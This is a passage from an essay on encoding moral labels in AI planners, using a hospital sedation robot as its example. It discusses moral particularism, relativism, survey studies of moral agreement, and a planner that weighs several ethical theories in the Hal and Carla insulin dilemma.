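The two sequences now differ, because one contains the markers for *keep-quiet*. The ban applies at any depth in the tree, so it also covers an injection that the planner reaches through *sedate*. No one has to label each injection with its purpose, and the planner can't choose a more convenient purpose.

| Encoding | Consent | Monitoring | Purpose alone |
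|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | Yes, with different preconditions | Only by merging two steps into one action | In an HTN library, if the method's author uses the right name |
| Purpose argument | No, unless the designer adds a precondition | No | In an HTN library, if the methods pass down the right value |
| Ethical rules as soft goals | Yes | Yes, with an extra fact | No |
| Temporal formulas | Yes | Yes | No |
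| Preferences over decomposition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations on complex actions | Yes | Yes, if monitoring is the next step | Only if the method's author adds an aspect |

The entries assume that the designer adds nothing the table doesn't mention. Temporal formulas could also detect the purpose if they had access to the *executing* facts, since those are ordinary facts in the state.

The markers can also block injections that should be allowed, because the fact *executing-keep-quiet* is true whenever that task is in progress, even if the injection belongs to another task. Planners of this type can interleave tasks. If the robot starts to calm a noisy patient by talking, then pauses to prepare the patient for surgery, the ban will wrongly block the injection needed for that preparation. Adding the patient's name to the fact helps only when the two tasks concern different patients.

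The tree also goes no higher than the task somebody gave the robot. A nurse who wants quiet could order the robot to prepare the noisy patient for the procedure, and none of the six encodings would detect the nurse's real purpose, because the system doesn't represent it.

Sohrabi and colleagues' planner solved all 81 test problems from three areas. With its better search strategy, it found a plan at least as good as its two competitors' in 71 of them, while the competitors did so in 21 and 13. These results give little evidence about preferences over parent tasks, which the competitors could not express. Sohrabi and colleagues tested their new constructs on another 18 travel problems, where they could only compare two versions of their own planner.

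### Features that change sides

An encoding can make a verdict depend on context and still count each feature in the same direction every time. If *u(patient is sedated)* = −1, sedation counts against every plan that leaves the patient sedated, although something else may outweigh it. This resembles W. D. Ross's view in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that a promise to do something always counts in favour of doing it, even when a stronger duty overrides the promise.

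Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, disagrees. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from the library. On the ward, drowsiness counts in favour of an injection before an operation and against one meant to keep the patient quiet. No fixed number can represent this, because its sign would have to change.

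Philosophers at the other extreme hold that some acts are wrong in every context. Anscombe argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that having an innocent person judicially executed is unjust whatever the consequences, and Aquinas thought the same of lying. Their position supports labels that ignore an action's purpose. If torture is always wrong, a label that made an exception for good purposes would wrongly permit some torture.

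Lists of absolutely prohibited acts describe more than physical movements. "Executing an innocent person" includes a fact about the victim, and lying involves saying what one believes to be false. A designer who believes in absolute prohibitions therefore has reason to attach them to descriptions such as "sedating a patient against their will for other people's convenience", and doesn't have to claim that pushing a needle into somebody's arm is always wrong. In a plan library, this description corresponds to a task, a method and a fact about consent, not to the primitive action *inject*.

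Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles against Dancy in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept for the sake of argument that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but reply that a principle can include the conditions under which this happens. One such principle is that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. Dancy admits that this is possible, but thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of morality fitted such principles. A conditional rule in a planner follows McKeever and Ridge's approach, and it works as long as its list of conditions is complete.

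Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases, which they could not do if right acts had no pattern in common. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write the pattern down or have a program learn it, though it may be far too complicated to state as a rule that a designer can read.

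Brad Hooker, in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000), raises the practical problem that people who follow no principles are hard to predict and therefore hard to trust. Hospital staff would want to know in advance when a robot will give an injection.

Dancy allows for default reasons, which count in a certain way unless something in the situation interferes. A label could work the same way. The action *inject* would count as bad by default, and the system would need a list of circumstances that cancel or reverse the label. How useful this is depends on how long the list has to be.

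### When people accept cutting in line

Experiments on a more ordinary rule suggest that the list can be long. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read scenarios set in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or an airport security check (6).

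In each scenario, someone wants to cut in line. At the deli, one customer has dropped a spoon and needs a new one, another wants a refill of tap water, a third wants to buy another soda, and a fourth is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in was OK. They also rated how much better or worse off it would make the person cutting in and the people waiting, on a scale from −50 to 50, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half gave the ratings first and half gave the yes-or-no answers first, but the order made no statistically significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

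The share of participants who said yes varied by degrees from scenario to scenario, whereas a fixed label on *cut-in-line* would predict the same answer everywhere. Awad and colleagues also considered a rule that allows cutting in only for people who don't want the main service (buying something at the deli, using the toilet or going through security). The scenarios did not fall into the two clear groups that this rule predicts. The rule is in effect a purpose argument with two possible values, so even a label that included this much about the purpose would have predicted the answers badly. Of all the ratings, the one for what would happen if everyone did the same was most strongly associated with the answers.

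Awad and colleagues take the graded results as a first sign that people don't use a simple rule. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so the same percentages could arise if different people used different simple rules. The scenarios also change several things at once. A diabetic who needs sugar and a customer who wants a soda differ in purpose, but also in health and in how long they can wait. So the study shows that context matters, but it doesn't isolate purpose the way the example of the two injections does. Awad and colleagues stress that they are describing what people consider acceptable, not what is acceptable.

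*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses similar data from 403 people and adds a classroom as a fourth setting. The scenarios differ in how long the person would hold up the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether they are violating the function of the line. Whether they are violating it depends partly on whether they have already waited once, as the customer with the dropped spoon has.

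Awad and colleagues also built a three-layer model that starts with the place and the reason, estimates who would be better or worse off, and then predicts whether a person will say yes. In the journal version of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report that this approach captures people's judgements more accurately than standard machine learning. In a later summary by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), however, the best version of the model and XGBoost, a standard method, both predicted 78.7 per cent of the answers correctly. The new model learned faster, taking 22 milliseconds compared with 109 for XGBoost.

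The middle layer is interesting for planners because designers can reuse its questions in different places. They can ask how long an action would delay others at a deli, an airport or a hospital, and need only new estimates for each.

### The price of context

Each distinction built into an action's label makes the label less reusable. If consent, monitoring and purpose each have two options, and a designer names every combination separately, one action becomes 2³ = 8 actions. Ten such distinctions would produce 1,024 actions, most of which the robot would never need.

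Sohrabi and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the preferences outside the library, so that users with different preferences can share the same methods. But the preferences refer to tasks by name. If another hospital's library calls the task *settle-ward* instead of *keep-quiet*, a ban on injections during *keep-quiet* has no effect there, and the staff get no warning.

*Principles2Plan* uses a language model to write new rules for each planning problem, because the rules depend heavily on context and are laborious to write by hand. In an earlier test of the method with a DeepSeek model, 82.2 per cent of the attempts to turn the rules into code succeeded. Users save some writing, but they must repeat their review for each problem.

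Labels that depend on context can also fail when the library grows. Suppose someone adds a task to stop confused patients from wandering at night, with sedation as one of its methods. A plain ban on *inject* would cover the new method, but a ban tied to *keep-quiet* wouldn't. The designer can instead forbid injections except for tasks on an approved list. The robot will then refuse to use *inject* for any new task until someone approves that task, including one to treat seizures, for which a sedative may be the right drug.

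## Do action labels presuppose universal moral standards?

Even a label that takes consent, monitoring and purpose into account expresses somebody's moral standard. Suppose a manufacturer gives *inject* a value of −1 whenever the robot's task is to keep the ward quiet, and sells the same plan library to hospitals in forty countries. A critic could object as follows:

1. A moral label in a shared library judges the action for every user in every place.
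2. Such a judgement is correct only if one moral standard holds for everyone.
3. No moral standard holds for everyone, or, if one does, nobody can identify it.
4. Therefore the labels in a shared library are incorrect, or nobody can know that they are correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep shared labels has to reject at least one of them.

### Where the objection comes from

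Critics of machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical judgement into machines, do not seem to have published this exact argument, but they defend parts of it. According to Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, the values in such machines are largely those of the engineers who build them or of their companies. This supports the premise that a few people's judgement reaches every user. Technology and Society's *The Thorny Issue of Programming* gives a popular version of the objection, asking whose morality should prevail when values vary with time and place. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, conclude from such variation that no single robot behaviour is appropriate everywhere. They respond by making the robot adjustable rather than giving up on machine ethics.

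The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended the other two premises in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), though not with machines in mind. He argued that people who make ordinary moral judgements claim that those judgements are binding whatever anyone wants or thinks, and that nothing in the world makes such a claim true. One of his reasons was that moral codes differ between societies. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. On his view, a moral label would be false whether the library had one user or many.

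In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) opposes machine ethics but thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, since otherwise there would be no point in struggling with them. His objection is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. In his example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma and whose organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. He has treated a grave decision as if it were like calculating mortgage payments, which a person can leave to an app without doing anything wrong.

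This is a good reason not to use a robot's label to answer Adam's question for him. It is a weaker objection to labels that restrict what a robot may do. A ban on sedating patients for the sake of quiet can record a decision that the hospital's staff have made and remain responsible for. Sparrow himself holds that designers and users do all the ethics involved in using such machines.

### Universal, absolute, objective and agreed

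People often confuse four properties that a moral standard can have. A planner records only two of them.

| Property | What it means | Where it appears in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | The standard applies to everyone, everywhere | In the label's scope, if the label mentions no user or place |
| Absolute | The standard has no exceptions | In a hard constraint |
| Objective | The standard is correct whatever anyone thinks of it | Nowhere |
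| Agreed upon | People accept the standard | Nowhere, unless the designer notes who approved it |

A hospital's rule never to photograph patients is absolute but not universal, because it binds only that hospital's staff. A standard can also be widely accepted and still be wrong. Sparrow gives the history of slavery as an example. Technology and Society calls moral standards "far from absolute", citing differences between cultures. These differences show disagreement, but they don't show that any standard has exceptions.

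Bernard Gert's *Common Morality* (2004) describes a morality that is universal but not absolute. Its ten rules, which include "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty", apply to all rational people, but each allows exceptions. To decide whether someone may break a rule, Gert first describes the case by its morally relevant features, such as the harms involved and what the people affected want. He then compares what would happen if everyone knew they were allowed to break the rule in cases of that kind with what would happen if everyone knew they were not. In a planner, every copy of the library would include Gert's rules as soft constraints, or as hard ones with long lists of exceptions.

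R. M. Hare used "universal" in a different sense. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who calls an act wrong must, to be consistent, say the same of every act that is like it in all relevant respects. Hare's example is a man who thinks he ought to have his debtor put in prison. If the man also owes money, he must accept that his own creditor ought to do the same to him. This requirement concerns the logic of words such as "ought", so two people can both satisfy it and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

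Hare also distinguished universal principles from general ones. "Never sedate anyone" is general. "Never sedate an adult who has refused, unless they are about to injure someone" is much more specific but equally universal, because it names no individual. Most rules in a planner are universal in this sense, since they use variables such as *patient* instead of proper names. If a label presupposes universal standards only in Hare's sense, using it commits the manufacturer to almost nothing.

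### Correct by whose standard?

The premise that a shared label needs a single standard for everyone is the weakest part of the argument. Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) explains how a moral judgement can be true without one. Harman considers judgements that somebody ought or ought not to do something, and gives them four parts:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

Here *A* is the agent, *D* is a type of act, *C* is the set of relevant considerations and *M* is a set of motivating attitudes, such as the intentions of people who have implicitly agreed to live by certain rules. Speakers usually leave *M* unsaid because they assume their listeners share it. Harman compares this to calling a dog large, which may be true relative to chihuahuas but false relative to dogs in general.

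The label *u(inject)* = −1 also leaves out the moral standards by which the action is judged. A designer could include them by writing *u(inject, M)* = −1, where *M* stands for the standards of a particular hospital. The label would then be correct if it matched those standards, even if no moral standards were universal.

This solution limits how we can criticise people who do not share our standards, and Harman accepts that limit. He imagines a contented employee of a criminal organisation, Murder, Incorporated, who grew up without any concern for outsiders. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill a bank manager, although we may still call him an enemy. Similarly, if a hospital sincerely approved of sedating patients to keep them quiet, a purely relative label could not imply that the hospital was mistaken. A manufacturer that wants to use its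 labels to criticise such a hospital needs a standard that also applies there.

A universal standard also need not produce uniform labels. Suppose "respect what competent patients want for themselves" applies to everyone. If one patient wants a sedative for a scan and another refuses it, the standard requires a different label in each case. People with different standards may also agree on a label. A utilitarian, a follower of Gert and a hospital lawyer may all condemn drugging a patient to spare the staff some noise, so they could share that label without settling their dispute over standards.

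More plausibly, the author of a label that mentions no user or place needs only a reason to think that the standards of everyone affected would support it. Whether any label meets this condition depends partly on how much people agree.

### What people agree on

For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, which determined who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex and social status. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

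The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which formed three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster with many Asian countries, and stronger in one with many Latin American countries. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality also distinguished more between people of high and low status.

The main criticism is that the website forced people to discriminate. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) asked similar questions but let participants choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so for features such as sex and status. The original answers may therefore show which of two bad rules people find less bad. The website's respondents were also volunteers, typically young men with a college education. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein add in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* that such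 results are not specific enough to help the designers of a particular application.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, found far more agreement by asking a different question. They tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They searched ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies and coded 3,460 paragraphs for whether people regarded each behaviour as good or bad.

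Of the 962 judgements the researchers found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where openly stealing could be admirable because it showed courage and dominance. Not all seven behaviours appeared in the records for every society, but the researchers found no society that regarded any of them as generally bad.

The weakness of this result is that societies need little in common to count as agreeing. Two societies count as agreeing that helping relatives is good even if one condemns giving a cousin a government job and the other expects it. The study recorded whether people approved of a behaviour, but not how they ranked it against the other six or whom they counted as part of the group. Curry and colleagues accept that societies may rank the seven differently. They also looked only for the behaviours in their theory, so the study cannot show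 how much people agree about matters such as sex, diet or the treatment of animals.

The two studies are compatible. People seem to agree widely on whether many kinds of behaviour are good or bad, and much less on how much each one matters when they conflict. This disagreement affects the ethical costs in Hayashi and Satoh's planner, which depend entirely on the size of the number given to an action, more than the deontological test of Lindner and colleagues, which uses only the number's sign. Under that test, two hospitals could share a label even if they disagreed about how bad the action is.

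Neither study can show whether there is a correct standard, because people can all agree on a wrong answer or disagree about a question that has a right one. The premise that no standard holds for everyone remains unproven. The weaker claim that nobody can identify the standard is more plausible for the weights than for the signs.

### Labels for one community

If labels can be relative to a community, a designer can give each community its own, but someone has to decide which community counts. A patient may come from one country, the nurse from another and the robot's owner from a third. Hayashi and colleagues' ethical checker, which they call relativist, also depends on whoever ordered its six criteria. Majority views are also a poor guide for people who don't share them. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that imposing a majority's values on a group with a different culture can itself be wrong,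 and the same applies within a single town or ward.

Writing labels to suit each place also takes a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car's ethical rule book to one place would take nearly 200 rules in several different orders and a national consultation. They propose a robot whose "character" a care home can adjust with three settings: how much the robot values the resident's autonomy, how much it values their wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

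They tested this in a simulation in which a resident repeatedly acknowledges a reminder to take medicine but doesn't take it. The robot can remind the resident again, make a note and move on, or alert a care worker. It has fixed rules, one of which requires an alert, but it may break a rule if its character allows this and a collection of expert opinions supports it. They ran the simulation with four robot characters in six cases, which differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had missed.

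When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, robots with different characters behaved differently. A robot that valued autonomy and accepted risk eventually only made a note. A more cautious robot that also valued autonomy kept reminding the resident, and one that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker after the second broken promise. In three of the six cases, including both in which the medicine was as vital as insulin, all four robots sent the alert at the first opportunity because the expert opinions supported the rule.

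Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked them to consider the robot's character, its rules and the expert opinions, so the ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character. In one case, an ethicist gave the two most autonomy-minded robots only a 3 because the ethicist thought they should have overruled the experts.

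The tunable robot also contains labels that a care home cannot change with the three settings. On the scale for autonomy, obeying the resident scores 1, making a note 0.5, reporting the resident −0.7 and physically restraining them −1. These scores are the same for all four characters, which differ only in how low a score they tolerate. The characters also share the same expert opinions, which come from one practitioner. A care home can replace these opinions, but a home that considered reporting a resident worse than briefly holding their arm would have to rewrite the scores.

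Designers must also decide who belongs to a community before they ask what it thinks. Nashed and colleagues define the *moral community* as everyone whose welfare a system has to consider. In their example, a driverless car with the right of way can let another car merge into its lane or keep going. For simplicity, they include only other motorists in the community, but they note that it could reasonably include cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers. A rule that treats all members of the community equally can still be unfair to a cyclist whom the designer left out.

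One paper compares three moral principles for a car that can let another car in or keep going. Act utilitarianism maximises everyone's total welfare, the Golden Rule limits how much the car may harm any one motorist, and the veil of ignorance requires similar prospects for motorists in similar situations, regardless of, for example, which lane they are in. Each principle has a tolerance, which is how far the car's behaviour may fall short of it. With a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always lets the other car in, the Golden Rule car always keeps going, and the veil of ignorance permits no policy at all. With a tolerance of 4, the car always keeps going under all three. The choice of tolerance can therefore affect the car's behaviour as much as the choice of principle.

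The design at least makes it easy to replace one community's principle with another's. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, separates the description of the task from the ethical principle, so engineers can change either without changing the other. Their demonstration robot crosses a library under two duties, to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. It takes a longer route than it would without these duties, which reduces its performance by 15.2 per cent.

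### A small set of common rules

Another response is to include only labels that almost everyone would accept. Gert's ten rules and the seven kinds of cooperation are two candidates. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two founders of machine ethics, offers a third. In it, Susan Leigh Anderson says everyone agrees that causing the least harm must be a central concern of any action or policy.

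People who agree on such a principle may stop agreeing once a programmer has to define it. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* gives the example of "do not kill", which is hard to reject because people interpret killing in different ways. A precise definition would no longer have everyone's support. On a hospital ward, the programmer would have to decide whether killing includes giving a dying patient a sedative that relieves distress but may shorten their life.

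"Least harm" has the same problem. In the medication example, an alert may prevent illness but takes away some of the resident's control over their own life. People who agree that both are harms may still disagree about which is greater. Gert thought that fully informed, impartial people could disagree about how to rank harms, and about whether the rules protect animals or fetuses as fully as they protect adults. A planner has to pick one answer, even though Gert's system often permits more than one.

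Common rules are most useful as hard constraints on extreme acts. Few hospitals would object to a shared library that prevented a robot from killing patients for their organs. But a care robot rarely has reason to consider killing a patient, while it has to decide every day what to do when a patient hasn't taken a pill. A small set of common rules therefore covers the worst actions but few of the decisions for which designers need labels.

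### Planning under several moral theories

A planner can also use several standards without deciding which is right. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* presents a method for this that also handles uncertain outcomes. The method is based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of *hypothetical retrospection*, which means imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether one would then regret having made it.

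Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, it has no reason to think it decided badly, because it knew the risk and took it for a good reason. If it chooses the beauty product, it may later regret missing the chance to save lives.

The planner compares *policies*, which specify what to do in each state at each time. It works in four steps:

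1. For each policy, it lists the possible *histories*, or courses of events, and their probabilities.
2. For each history, it forms the argument that the policy was right even though it led to this history.
3. It looks for attacks on each argument. A history of another policy attacks it under a moral theory if that history turned out better by the theory's standard and the other policy also had better prospects from the start. The second condition means that bad luck alone does not count against a decision.
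4. It adds up the probabilities of the attacked histories, counting a history once for each theory that attacks it, and chooses the policy with the lowest total.

The total is the policy's *non-acceptability*:

*N*(policy) = Σ *P*(*h*) × (number of theories that attack *h*), for all histories *h* of the policy

If some theories matter more than others, the people responsible can rank them. A theory then cannot support an attack on a policy that is better than the alternative under a higher-ranking theory.

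The example is a dilemma from the philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both may live, or one or both may die. Each death counts as −10.

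Suppose the planner uses utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, with equal rank. The expected utility of waiting is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, and that of stealing is −5. The attacks in this table follow from the published probabilities and rules:

| Policy and outcome | Probability | Utility | Utilitarianism attacks | The ban attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | No | No |
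| Wait: Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Steal: both live | 0.60 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Steal: one dies | 0.30 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal: both die | 0.10 | −20 | No | Yes |

Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1, so Hal should wait. Ranking the theories equally favours the ban, because it attacks every outcome of stealing, including the one in which everybody lives, while utilitarianism attacks waiting only when Hal dies. If the planner also included a theory based only on Hal's welfare, that theory would attack the same outcome as utilitarianism. Waiting would then have a non-acceptability of 2 × 0.84 = 1.68, and Hal should steal. Whoever chooses the theories can therefore change the result by dividing one concern into two, as with the votes among criteria in Hayashi and colleagues' checker.

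### Results for Hal and Carla

The experiments use a more detailed version with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal also has a 0.2 chance of being caught on his way to Carla's house. He can leave one of two sums of money, and the larger has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

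| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranks first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranks first | Steal | 0 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Each ranking gives a sensible result by its own standard. If the ranking puts Carla first, Hal may not expose her to any risk, and if it puts Hal first, any chance of saving him justifies the theft. A score above 0 indicates a moral dilemma, in which every policy is open to some moral objection.

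The paper suggests that the dilemma in the first row arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. The planner's own rules suggest that it arises from the risk to Carla instead. No policy gives Hal better prospects than stealing, so the theory about his welfare cannot attack that policy. The published probabilities support this explanation. To take the insulin, Hal must survive the trip, avoid being caught and survive the search, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. If Carla then faces 18 steps without insulin, the chance that Hal takes it and she dies is 0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.109, which matches the published score.

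The same calculation explains the effect of the ban, which raises the score by 0.128. The ban counts for so little because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything. In the two-hour version it counted for 1, because Hal was certain to take the insulin. People who consider stealing absolutely wrong would hardly accept that a planned theft is less serious if the thief will probably die on the way. They would have to insist that the ban rank first, and others would object to that. Compensation reduces the ban's contribution to 0.3 × 0.128 ≈ 0.038, since the larger sum fails to cover the cost in three cases out of ten. (The published table ranks Carla's welfare below the others in this run, but the score fits equal ranks.)

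The method can also include an ordinary goal and a budget, which limits how much the agent may spend on acting morally before it reaches the goal. When the goal was for Hal to get insulin, the planner chose a policy that included stealing and gave it a score of 0, even though stealing was banned. The planner had already discarded every policy over the budget, and none of the others was better by the standards in use. A score of 0 therefore means only that the agent had no better option within its budget, so the choice of budget can make a theft look blameless.

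The planner solved these small problems, with 286 combinations of state and time, in less than a tenth of a second. The time and memory it needs probably grow exponentially, so the paper recommends the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

The planner shows that a machine can act on moral standards that no one has proved universal. It still needs a list of theories, a ranking, a value for each death and a rule for combining the results, and it applies these to Hal and Carla whether or not they agree. The paper leaves the choice of theories to the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve the system, and these groups may well want different theories.

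### Who may set the labels

This is a political question, and a correct moral theory would not answer it. Even if a manufacturer knew for certain that a patient was wrong to refuse a sedative before a scan, that knowledge would not give it the right to make the robot inject the patient. A hospital's ethics committee may also have the authority to forbid certain injections even if there is no moral truth about them, just as a town can set a speed limit without discovering the one correct speed.

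Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* similarly distinguishes combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. Research on machine ethics usually combines considerations, while work on aligning AI with human values tends to combine views. A planner that balances Hal's life against Carla's combines two considerations without taking either person's views into account.

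One answer is to leave the labels to experts. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson argues that ethicists who know the relevant field should help derive the principles. In her example of a patient who refuses treatment, the system rated each option from −2 to +2 for how far it respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm and did good. From cases with clear answers, it learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or the loss of a great benefit. This works where ethicists agree, but she acknowledges that they disagree about many life-and-death decisions.

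She now accepts a role for the public in setting rules for driverless cars. If people could vote on what the cars should do in a fatal emergency, they might be more willing to allow them, and fewer people would die on the roads. This argument justifies the vote by its results, so it would support any rule that made the cars popular. If most people in a very unequal country wanted cars to spare the rich, it would support that too, unless some other principle forbade it.

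Nashed and colleagues recommend meeting with the people a system affects, perhaps with social scientists guiding the discussion. Such meetings take much more work than an online survey, but they can bring out details that a survey misses, such as whether patients on a certain ward would rather have noise or sedatives. They also let people object to the question being asked.

The argument about universal standards therefore fails at its second premise, because a label can be correct for a particular hospital, or acceptable under several standards at once. But it leaves a reasonable demand on anyone who shares a plan library, which is to state whose standard each label expresses and who may change it. An invented entry could look like this:

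```
label       inject(patient, sedative) during keep-quiet
value       forbidden
standard    ethics committee of hospital A, March 2026
applies to  all patients of hospital A
changes     the committee, after hearing patients and staff
```

A second hospital that installed the library would see that its own committee had not approved this label, and could adopt, change or delete it. If it deleted the label, nothing in the robot's planning would count against the injection, so patients would have to take their complaint to that hospital's committee.
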